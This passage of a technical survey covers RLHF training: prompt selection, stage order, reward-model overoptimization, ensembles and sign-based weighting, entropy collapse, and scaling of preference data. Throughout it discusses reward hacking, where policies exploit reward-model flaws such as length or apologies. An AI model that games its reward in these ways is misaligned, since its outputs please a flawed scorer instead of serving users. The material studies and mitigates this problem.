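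Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, reached the opposite conclusion about low-scoring prompts. They took more than 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and ranked them by the average reward of ten answers from the policy. For DPO training, they sampled five answers per prompt and paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. The table shows win rates for the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 SFT model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are corrected for answer length.

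| Prompts used for DPO | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2.0 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Highest-scoring 30% | 38.9 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

The team varied the share of prompts kept and found the best value for Tulu using AlpacaEval itself, so the Arena-Hard gains of 1.3 and 1.9 points over the full set are more reliable than the AlpacaEval gains. Better answers to the difficult prompts, including answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, did not improve overall results. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a stronger model of the same size as Tulu, the hardest quarter of the prompts worked about as well as a random sample of the others (34.3 against 34.8).

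The two teams' scores measure different things, which probably explains much of the conflict. Xiao and colleagues compared raw rewards across prompts, but after Bradley-Terry training, only reward gaps between answers to the same prompt are meaningful. A low average reward could mean that the policy answers badly or that the reward model gives low scores to that kind of request. Still, GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the Xiao team's ranking in more than 85% of cases. Shen and colleagues compared each answer with a reference for the same prompt and then adjusted for domain. They also trained their policies against the reward model for thousands of steps, which gave the policies far more opportunity to exploit it than DPO does on a fixed set of pairs.

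Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, assumed a perfect reward model to rule out errors in the reward. They called a pair easy if its two answers had very different rewards. Easier pairs gave better results with DPO, with GRPO and in reward-model training, especially for smaller models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. This suggests that hard examples are not better in general. The low-scoring prompts in the ByteDance study may have helped mainly because the high-scoring ones were easy to game.

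### Prompts that the reward model can judge

The formula for $U(p)$ applies to rewards that mark an answer right or wrong. A learned reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so nearly every prompt changes the policy, whether or not the difference in score means anything. For RLHF in the strict sense, it therefore matters more that the reward model can judge the answers.

*Rufus-Air* tried prompts from two datasets in its final RLHF stage, which used an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. Prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, damaged coding and instruction-following until *Rufus-Air* filtered out examples with missing or degenerate responses. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 offered more varied tasks, but the reward model could not score them reliably. With HelpSteer3 prompts, reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning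 and instruction-following got worse. *Rufus-Air* therefore used 75,815 filtered HH-RLHF prompts. With these, the policy's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing, and the other monitored benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points.

Wang and colleagues had a similar experience with Nemotron-Cascade. Prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often made RLHF unstable or caused it to collapse, so they used only prompts from that data. They also removed math prompts, because including them lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2%. Yet 36,000 of the 82,000 pairs used to train their 72-billion-parameter reward model came from HelpSteer3. A set of prompts that one reward model cannot handle may therefore be usable with another, and more varied prompts help only as far as the reward model can score the responses reliably.

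Hard prompts have another drawback when the judge is noisy. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which hides how large the difference between answers was. If one of 16 answers beats the others, it gets the same boost whether it won by 1.0 or by 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 may just be a grading error. In a web-search training stage, *Rufus-Air* kept questions that the policy answered correctly in one to three of eight attempts, so groups with a lone success were common. Without the division, scores on held-out questions ranged from 55.8 to 64.8 over the run, compared with 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

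### Which domain should come first?

Shen and colleagues began with code alone because unit tests are hard to game, then gradually added mathematics and finally everything else. They wanted the policy to improve on tasks with reliable rewards before it began to exploit the unreliable ones. *Rufus-Air* followed the same principle across separate training stages.

Wang and colleagues did the reverse in NVIDIA's first recipe. They put RLHF first because it made answers shorter and less repetitive, which helped the later mathematics and code stages. NVIDIA's next recipe, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), changed the order again and described the best order as "not a universal constant" because it depends on the model and its earlier training.

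| Recipe | Order of training |
|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Code, then mathematics, then all domains |
| *Rufus-Air* | Reasoning, code, instruction-following, tool use, RLHF |
| Wang and colleagues | RLHF, instruction-following, mathematics, code, software engineering |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | Instruction-following, mixed domains, distillation, RLHF, long texts, code, software engineering |

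Interference between stages explains part of the latest change. Training on exact instructions can lower ArenaHard scores, and a later RLHF stage can reverse the drop. This works only if RLHF leaves instruction-following intact. In the second recipe, which used a generative reward model, RLHF had a negligible effect on instruction-following scores, although according to the paper, RLHF can come partly at the expense of that skill.

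Few studies test training order directly. The *Rufus-Air* team found that instruction-following training achieved more after the reasoning stage than directly after SFT. NVIDIA changed the data, rewards and order together, so we can't tell from its two recipes which order is better. In the ByteDance ablation, which isolates the effect of order on a full mix of tasks, training on code and mathematics early raised the larger policy's overall score by 0.3 points.

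## Why do the gains stop while the reward keeps rising?

In the GLM4 run, the reward kept rising long after benchmark scores leveled off. Researchers have proposed four explanations for results like this. The reward model may be inaccurate, so the policy learns to raise the reward without writing better answers. The policy may have lost variety, so it rarely produces anything new. The prompts may no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Or the policy may have reached a limit set by its pretraining.

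| Explanation | What the training reward should do | What should restore the gains |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate reward model | Keep rising | A more accurate reward |
| Loss of variety | Level off along with quality | Methods that keep responses varied |
| Prompts that no longer separate answers | Level off along with quality | Prompts with mixed results |
| Pretraining ceiling | Level off, if the reward is accurate | A better pretrained model |

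When the reward rises without further gains, this therefore suggests a problem with the reward model, though a policy can also overfit its training prompts. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model against a verifier. When they made more updates on each batch of responses, the training reward rose, but average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks improved by less than one point.

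### The curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues used their gold model to measure the effect of an inaccurate reward model directly. They expressed gold reward as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence in nats, and set the starting policy's reward to zero:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The first curve is for best-of-N and the second for reinforcement learning with PPO. The constant $a$ sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and $b$ sets how quickly the returns shrink. Each method has its own $a$ and $b$.

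The team found these formulas by trial and error. They chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The PPO formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope becomes infinite.

Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-N the slope is $a - 2bd$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

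For PPO the slope is $a - b\log d - b$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\,a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d^*) = b\,d^*$$

(A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum best-of-N score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Suppose that $a = 1$ and that a better reward model lowers $b$ by a fifth. These values are invented for illustration:

| Method | $b$ | $d$ at the peak | KL at the peak (nats) | Gold reward at the peak |
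|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 0.20 | 2.50 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| Best-of-N | 0.16 | 3.13 | 9.77 | 1.56 |
| PPO | 0.50 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 1.36 |
| PPO | 0.40 | 4.48 | 20.09 | 1.79 |

With the better reward model, the peak gold reward is 25% higher for best-of-N and 32% higher for PPO, and both peaks come later. Reaching the new best-of-N peak would take about 48,000 samples per answer instead of 1,400. At 1,400 samples, the better reward model raises gold reward from 1.25 to 1.50, and the other 46,600 samples add only 0.06. So in this example, the better reward model helps mainly by improving the result of the same amount of optimization, and only a little by allowing more.

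In the experiments, $b$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. For PPO, a single value of $a$ fitted every reward-model size, so a larger reward model helped only by lowering $b$. More comparisons also raised gold reward, though the pattern was less regular.

### How selection picks up errors

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N = 10, the proxy reward model, which had only 12 million parameters, ranked "A sponge" highest. With N = 100, it ranked an answer about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. A larger sample is more likely to include an answer that the proxy overrates. The gold model makes mistakes too. With N = 30,000, the proxy's top answer was about a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge.

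Gao and colleagues show how this works in a simple case. Let the proxy score $s$ be the gold reward $g$ plus independent random noise $z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score $s$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

If quality and luck have equal variance, only half of a high score reflects quality, so picking the highest score selects for luck as well as quality.

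Noise of this kind slows the gains but can't reverse them. With both variances equal to 1, the expected gold reward of the chosen response is 1.09 at N = 10, 1.77 at N = 100, 2.29 at N = 1,000 and 2.72 at N = 10,000. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before, because extreme values become rarer. But the expected gold reward never falls, because it increases with the proxy score.

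Even a perfect reward model would give diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain for any policy within $K$ nats of its starting point. If gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain is at most $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive number $t$. The smallest value of this expression, at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives

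$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

A policy can gain at most two standard deviations at a KL divergence of 2 nats and four at 8 nats, so doubling the maximum gain takes four times the divergence. The number of comparisons also limits the gain.

### Why quality falls

Under the assumptions above, a fall requires errors that grow as the policy moves away from the responses used to train the reward model. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. The policy can then write answers far longer than any in that data, where extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the $b$ term to errors like this and interpret $a$ as reflecting the loss to noise, but they did not test this division separately. Noise could also cause a fall if it broke the assumptions above, for example if very large errors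 were common enough to dominate the highest scores.

Reward models can learn to reward stranger features than length. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that gave high scores to responses containing apologies.

Reward model errors matter when they favor responses that optimization can make more common. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every score is harmless, because the reward model still ranks all responses correctly and best-of-N works just as well.

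In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used this point to interpret a more recent case in which the gold score rose and then fell. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical and scientific questions. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers against rubrics during training, and every 20 steps Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, gave the gold score for answers to separate test questions. On a medical test, the 8-billion-parameter model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. On a science test, the gold score fell by about 22 points from its peak. If Claude were only stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout but would not fall while GPT-4o-mini's rose.

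### A KL penalty mostly stops the policy earlier

The usual defense against overoptimization is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues varied its strength using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty stopped the policy at a shorter distance from its starting point, much as ending the run early would, but the gold reward at any given distance stayed the same. The proxy reward at a given distance rose, so the gap between proxy and gold reward widened.

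The team warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. They set the penalty to zero in all their other PPO experiments. PPO's built-in limit on update size seemed to lead to less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, though they could not explain why.

If a penalty acts like early stopping, it can keep a policy near its peak but can't raise the peak. Raising it requires changing the reward or how training uses it.

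### Combining several reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The seeds changed the order of the data and the starting values of the final layer. They then tried three ways to combine the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

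$$R = \text{mean} - \lambda \times \text{variance}$$

Suppose five reward models score a response 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7. The mean is 3, the lowest score is 2, and the variance is 4, so subtracting $\lambda = 0.5$ times the variance from the mean gives a penalized score of 1. A second response that gets 2.5 from every model has a lower mean but ranks higher by lowest score and by penalized score. Using either of those two scores as the reward reduces the chance that the policy exploits a mistake that only one model makes.

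The main experiments used a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and 44-million-parameter reward models. With best-of-N, gold reward did not decline under either the lowest-score rule or the disagreement penalty up to N = 12,500, the largest number tested, so any peak had moved beyond 8.4 nats. Final gold reward was about 30% higher than with a single reward model, and about 75% higher when the team mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. With those noisy labels, averaging the reward models' scores still led to overoptimization.

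PPO was a harder test for the ensemble. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent the decline, which lowered performance a lot.

An ensemble cannot detect an error that all its members share, which is a serious weakness when the members start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same comparisons.

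### Checking whether an update points the right way

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann et al., 2026) uses a single reward model and changes how the policy learns from it. In GRPO and its variants, a response's advantage is its score relative to its group. Training makes the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward model gets the sign wrong, training reinforces a bad answer or suppresses a good one.

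The team therefore estimated how easily each sign could flip. The last layer of a reward model computes a weighted sum of features of the response, and the smallest change in those weights that would flip the sign is

$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar{h}\rVert}$$

Here $A_j$ is the advantage of response $j$, $h_j$ is its list of features, and $\bar{h}$ is the average of these lists across the group. The sign of a response's advantage is fragile if the advantage is small but the response's features are unusual. The team multiplied each advantage by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta_j$, where $\epsilon$ sets how cautious the update is. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, a response with $\Delta_j = 0.5$ keeps 80% of its advantage. A response with $\Delta_j = 0.05$ gets a multiplier of −1, which reverses its update.

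They tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The table shows how often a separate gold judge preferred the policy's answer to a reference answer.

| Policy and task | SFT model | Ordinary training | Ensemble with disagreement penalty | Sign-based weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, summaries | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
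| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, summaries | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, AlpacaFarm | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, AlpacaFarm | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 50.8 |

With the smallest Pythia policy, gold reward under ordinary training peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then fell. Sign-based weighting ended with a gold reward above that peak, at a much lower KL divergence, so it did better than even perfectly timed early stopping would have. It added almost no computing time. It still needed a KL penalty, because gold reward collapsed under both methods when the penalty was very weak (0.001).

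The gain was much smaller or absent in some other settings. With Qwen2.5 1.5B on summaries, ordinary training did slightly better, and a method that changes reward-model training did better still, at 78.3%. The team chose every method's settings by the gold judge's win rate, and no people rated the answers. The ensemble had only three members, each smaller than the single reward model, which may partly explain why it did worse than in the study by Coste and colleagues.

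Instead of keeping each rubric fixed, Yang and colleagues dropped a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step, so the policy could not rely on the same shortcut every time. Dropping 50% raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test. It raised the peak score less, from 31.2% to 31.5% on the medical test and from 67.5% to 69.8% on the science test, so most of the benefit was a smaller decline after the peak.

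### Loss of variety

Gains can stop even when the reward is accurate. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to a fall in the policy's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its next word is. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same response each time, so it has few alternatives to learn from.

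They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, using verifiers. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. By update 800, both figures were above 93%. A simple formula related performance $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R = -c\,e^{H} + m$$

The constants $c$ and $m$ depend on the model and the data. The formula's ceiling is $m - c$, reached when entropy is zero. For Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted final performance 200 steps later with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

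Entropy falls because training mostly reinforces responses that are already likely. The usual clipping rule adds to this. According to *DAPO* (2025), a ByteDance paper on training reasoning models, the rule stops reinforcing a word once its probability has risen by 20% in one round. A word with a probability of 1% can therefore rise only to 1.2%, while one at 90% can rise almost to 100%. *DAPO* increased the limit to 28%, which kept entropy higher and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%.

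Cui and colleagues used verifiers and removed prompts on which every response was right or every response was wrong, so neither a bad reward model nor such prompts can easily explain the plateaus they saw. But entropy and performance could both level off because learning is slowing, without one causing the other.

Experiments that control entropy have mixed results. When Jin and colleagues kept entropy near its starting level, accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and overtook that of the ordinary run, which had leveled off early. This supports the idea that low entropy can limit learning, but it also shows that a policy can improve without losing entropy. Across their runs, entropy was almost uncorrelated with accuracy on MATH500 (0.09) and had a strong negative correlation with accuracy on LiveCodeBench (−0.89).

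Cui and colleagues also proposed two methods that limit the updates that cause most of the fall in entropy. According to the *Recipe* documentation for verl, an open-source training library, the better method beat GRPO by an average of 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 points for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that policies trained to keep their entropy perform better and remain easier to train on new tasks.

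Yet higher entropy does not guarantee better results. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters and found that ranking them by entropy did not match ranking them by final accuracy. One method drove entropy almost to zero early in training, but its 7-billion-parameter model still scored 71.0% on MATH500, against 77.2% for the best. In another run, which used one of the Cui team's two entropy-preserving methods, MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as responses grew to the length limit.

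Loss of variety is a weaker explanation for the GLM4 plateau, because the policy kept finding responses that earned more reward. Low entropy in RLHF may also result from overoptimization. In the rubric experiments, the ordinary policy's responses became uniform and template-like late in training, as expected if the policy had found a wording that the judge scores too highly.

### Prompts on which every response scores the same

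GRPO gets no training signal from prompts whose responses all earn the same reward. *DAPO* found that the share of prompts answered correctly every time kept rising during training, so each batch contained fewer useful ones. It therefore kept sampling until every prompt in the batch had both right and wrong answers. This raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the paper's changes. But *DAPO* added this change last, so the gain could differ if it were used alone.

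Prompts whose responses all get the same score can also limit a policy's improvement if training includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a model on 190 mathematics problems that it had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The model had no differences in reward to learn from, so the KL penalty, which only discourages change, dominated the updates.

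Added instructions can make some of these prompts useful again. *P^2O* (2026) added instruction templates to problems on which every response had failed. In 202 groups, at least one response then succeeded, and the average variance of the rewards within a group rose from 0 to 0.12.

This mechanism mainly affects training with verifiers, because learned reward models rarely give tied scores. In RLHF, a prompt from which the policy has nothing left to learn still produces updates. These may follow errors in the scores, so the reward model's accuracy matters here too.

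### A ceiling set by pretraining

Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model use abilities it already has. If so, gains should stop once the model uses them reliably, even if the reward keeps rising. Cui and colleagues found conditional support for this. If entropy runs out, performance reaches a ceiling that they could predict. But they argue that the loss of entropy causes this ceiling, rather than any basic limit of reinforcement learning.

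Several RLHF runs stopped improving before they reached the limit of what their pretrained models could do. Changing only the reward raised their peak quality, which should not happen if pretraining had set that peak. Baldo and colleagues raised the peak by changing the reward during the run, and Ono's team ended above the earlier peak with the same starting policy and reward model. A limit set by pretraining also cannot by itself explain why quality falls after the peak.

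The GLM4 results support the same conclusion, though less clearly. The policy's average score was slightly higher with the larger reward model, so it could have improved more than it did with the smaller one. Continuing training from the plateau with a verifier would show how much further the policy could improve.

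## How much is another preference comparison worth?

If the gains usually stop because the reward model is inaccurate, the obvious remedy is to train it on more preference comparisons. This may make the reward model better at predicting which of two answers people prefer, which researchers measure as accuracy on held-out pairs. It may also lead a policy optimized against the reward model to write better answers. Developers want better answers, but accuracy is much easier to measure, so most of the evidence concerns accuracy.

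### Accuracy in the early studies

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Each doubling of the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. With a constant gain per doubling, the value of each extra comparison falls quickly as the dataset grows. The first 1.1-point gain took 8,000 extra comparisons, and the third took 32,000.

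Held-out accuracy has little room to show further improvement once a reward model agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of the pairs they judged. On news summaries, which the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had not trained on, it agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, while labellers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time.

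Meta later collected about 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models, over 20 times as many. As weekly batches arrived, the team trained reward models of several sizes on the growing dataset. Accuracy rose with more data and, according to *Llama 2* (2023), had "not yet plateaued" with all of it. But volume may not explain the whole rise, because later batches also differed in kind: they compared answers from Meta's latest chat models at the time.

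The helpfulness reward model in that project chose correctly on 63.2% of pairs overall, but its accuracy depended on how much better annotators had rated one answer than the other. It was 80.7% on pairs where one answer was rated significantly better, and only 54.7% where the difference was negligible. Meta considered accuracy on the clearly different pairs more important for the policy, so a reward model with an unimpressive average can still be useful.

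### Fifteen million forum votes

Two studies from 2025 used well over a million pairs. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba and Fudan University used votes on public forums instead of paid annotators. For each question, they sampled two replies with different net votes and labeled the higher-voted one as preferred. They collected about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on them, using each pair once.

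They then measured the pairwise loss on 12 test sets from other sources. Whether more data helped depended on the kind of judgment:

| Kind of judgment | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting answers with planted errors, or polished but off-topic ones (3 tests) | Kept improving | Kept improving | Kept improving |
| Telling correct answers from incorrect ones (6 tests) | No improvement | Mixed: weak gains on some tests, higher loss on others | Kept improving |
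| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 (3 tests) | No improvement | No improvement | No improvement |

Loss on the preference tests leveled off quickly or rose. Wang and colleagues attribute some of this to style. Early in training, their models relied heavily on length. They were right on 82% of pairs in which the longer answer had won, but on only 57% of those in which the shorter one had. Accuracy on the pairs won by the shorter answer then rose with the logarithm of the amount of data, while accuracy on the others held steady. The models thus came to rely less on length, while some of the preference tests still favored long answers. Correcting for length and formatting made the 72-billion-parameter model look better than the 7-billion one on most of these tests, but scores still did not improve with more data, and the team does not explain why.

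This plateau is inconvenient because it occurs on open-ended requests, where judgments are subjective and developers most need a learned reward. In mathematics and code, programs can check many of the answers.

The source of the pairs also mattered. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 pairs from StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With the same number of pairs, it scored 77.0% when trained on Reddit and 69.0% when trained on Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83.3%, so the advantage did not depend on covering many subjects.

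### Twenty-six million curated pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources and tried to remove or correct the bad labels. They worked in two stages:

1. Annotators checked a small set of pairs, using search engines and running code where that helped. Language models labeled many more, with similar human-checked pairs as examples. The team chose pairs that resembled those its current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about one million pairs.
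2. For the remaining tens of millions, no people were involved. The pipeline kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its label and otherwise usually asked the language models to decide.

The result was 26 million curated pairs, which the team used to train reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

An experiment on an earlier version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, tested the effects of volume and quality separately. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the small seed dataset did not improve the reward model. With curated pairs, the average score across benchmarks kept rising, and it rose most in the second stage, which added the most data. Flipping the labels of pairs that curation had discarded and adding them back raised the score further. In another run, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of the mixture, outperformed the best earlier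 open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

Labeling pairs more carefully had a large effect. In a test on similar sets of pairs, a reward model that started at 71.0 gained 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer should contain, and 3.2 points when they followed the full procedure with outside tools. Reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 is too large for that. Filtering by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points.

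The Skywork results also suggest that subjective judgment can improve beyond the WorldPM plateau. On human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, Skywork's previous 8-billion-parameter reward model was right 62.2% of the time and the new one 77.3%. WorldPM used votes from the same site as one of its preference tests, so its flat curves may reflect the limits of training on forum votes rather than a general limit on learning preferences. Or the Skywork data may have resembled the Arena test more closely. Liu and colleagues report their data-scaling curves only as averages over several benchmarks, so the curves can't show which explanation is right.

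### Accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy gain

Experiments have found that a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. *Llama 2* had earlier argued that, with everything else equal, greater accuracy leads directly to a better chat model.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, a set of reward models that score an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Before training on human rankings, the models learn to tell whether two answers came from the same language model. The 1.8-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions predicted human preferences about equally well. But training Llama 3.1 8B with PPO raised its average score over 20 benchmarks from 47.4 to 52.7 with the smaller reward model and to 56.3 with the larger.

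Removing the first training stage had a similar effect. The reward models remained competitive at predicting preferences, but a different policy, InternLM3 8B, scored 60.8 with the 7-billion-parameter reward model, compared with 63.2 when the stage was included. These experiments varied the reward model's size and training method, not the number of human comparisons. They show only that flat reward model accuracy need not mean flat policy performance, or the reverse.

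WorldPM trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on the same in-house preferences, but trained one on the 15 million forum pairs first. It then used each to train QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with GRPO. Compared with the policy trained without the forum pairs, the policy trained with them scored higher on in-house tests by 7.9 points in code, 5.0 in instruction-following and 4.6 in creative writing, but only 1.1 in open question answering. Creative writing is a subjective task, and the policy improved at it even though the forum pairs had not lowered the loss on preference tests.

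The useful amount of data also depended on how the policy was judged. Wang and colleagues used reward models from different points in training to choose the best of 256 answers. With the 72-billion-parameter model, AlpacaEval results peaked after 0.6 million pairs, while Arena-Hard results improved until about 10 million. The reward model chose shorter answers as training went on, and Arena-Hard's judge is instructed to value conciseness, while AlpacaEval's is not.

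Training a reward model on forum pairs first helped more when fewer, better comparisons were available for the next stage. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, adding the forum stage before training on HelpSteer2, a carefully labeled set of about 7,000 comparisons, raised the style-controlled Arena-Hard score of best-of-64 answers from 65.1 to 70.2. When the next stage used about 800,000 comparisons instead, the score rose only from 72.8 to 74.3.

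### The first 2,000 comparisons

In the synthetic experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance, and using them to select answers brought little gold reward. Above that number, every reward model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, although the team notes that other results inside OpenAI contradicted this.

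A reward model trained on few comparisons also receives few updates, so the team checked whether it needed more training rather than more data. They compared one pass over 2,000 comparisons, four passes over the same 2,000, and one pass over 8,000. The last two involve the same number of updates. A reward model that guesses at random has a pairwise loss of log 2, or 0.693.

| Training | Validation loss | Improvement on chance |
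|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 0.007 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 0.038 |

Four passes over the same data left gold reward unchanged, while four times as much data raised it substantially. But the team deliberately chose amounts of data on either side of the threshold, where new data helps most, so the gap might be smaller at 100,000 comparisons. Still, Meta also trained its Llama 2 reward models for a single pass, because longer training had led to overfitting.

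Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more data. This would link the returns from more data to the returns from a larger reward model, within one family of models. But they could not find a formula for the effect of data as clean as the one for reward-model size.

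### A limit on what M comparisons can buy

Aouad and colleagues proposed such a formula in September 2026. Their theory assumes a large stock of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Any given prompt makes each response a suitable answer with probability $p$. The developer compares $M$ pairs, chosen without knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come, and then uses the results to pick a suitable response. The gain $\Delta$ is the expected gold reward of that choice minus $\mu$. For any policy within $K$ nats of a starting policy that knows nothing about the rewards,

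$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The quantity $p$ is the fraction of compared responses that could answer a given prompt, so it describes how well comparisons carry over between prompts. Every response could answer every prompt if $p = 1$, but only one in a thousand could answer a given prompt if $p = 0.001$, which makes most comparisons irrelevant to that prompt.

The proof has two halves, one for each term in the minimum. The first half gives the limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ from the previous section. The starting policy picks blindly, so the reward $R$ of its choice is an ordinary draw from the normal distribution, and the average of $e^{t(R-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for any positive number $t$. A standard inequality from information theory relates the averages of any quantity $f$ under the two policies:

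$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f] \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{f}\big]$$

Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ and dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$, which leads to that limit.

The second half concerns the data. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses. The developer has learned nothing about any other response, so picking one of those gains nothing on average. At best, the developer would know the exact reward of every compared response and take the highest one that suits the prompt. Let $Z$ be the gain from doing so, or zero if no suitable response is above average. On average, at most $2pM$ compared responses suit the prompt, so

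$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

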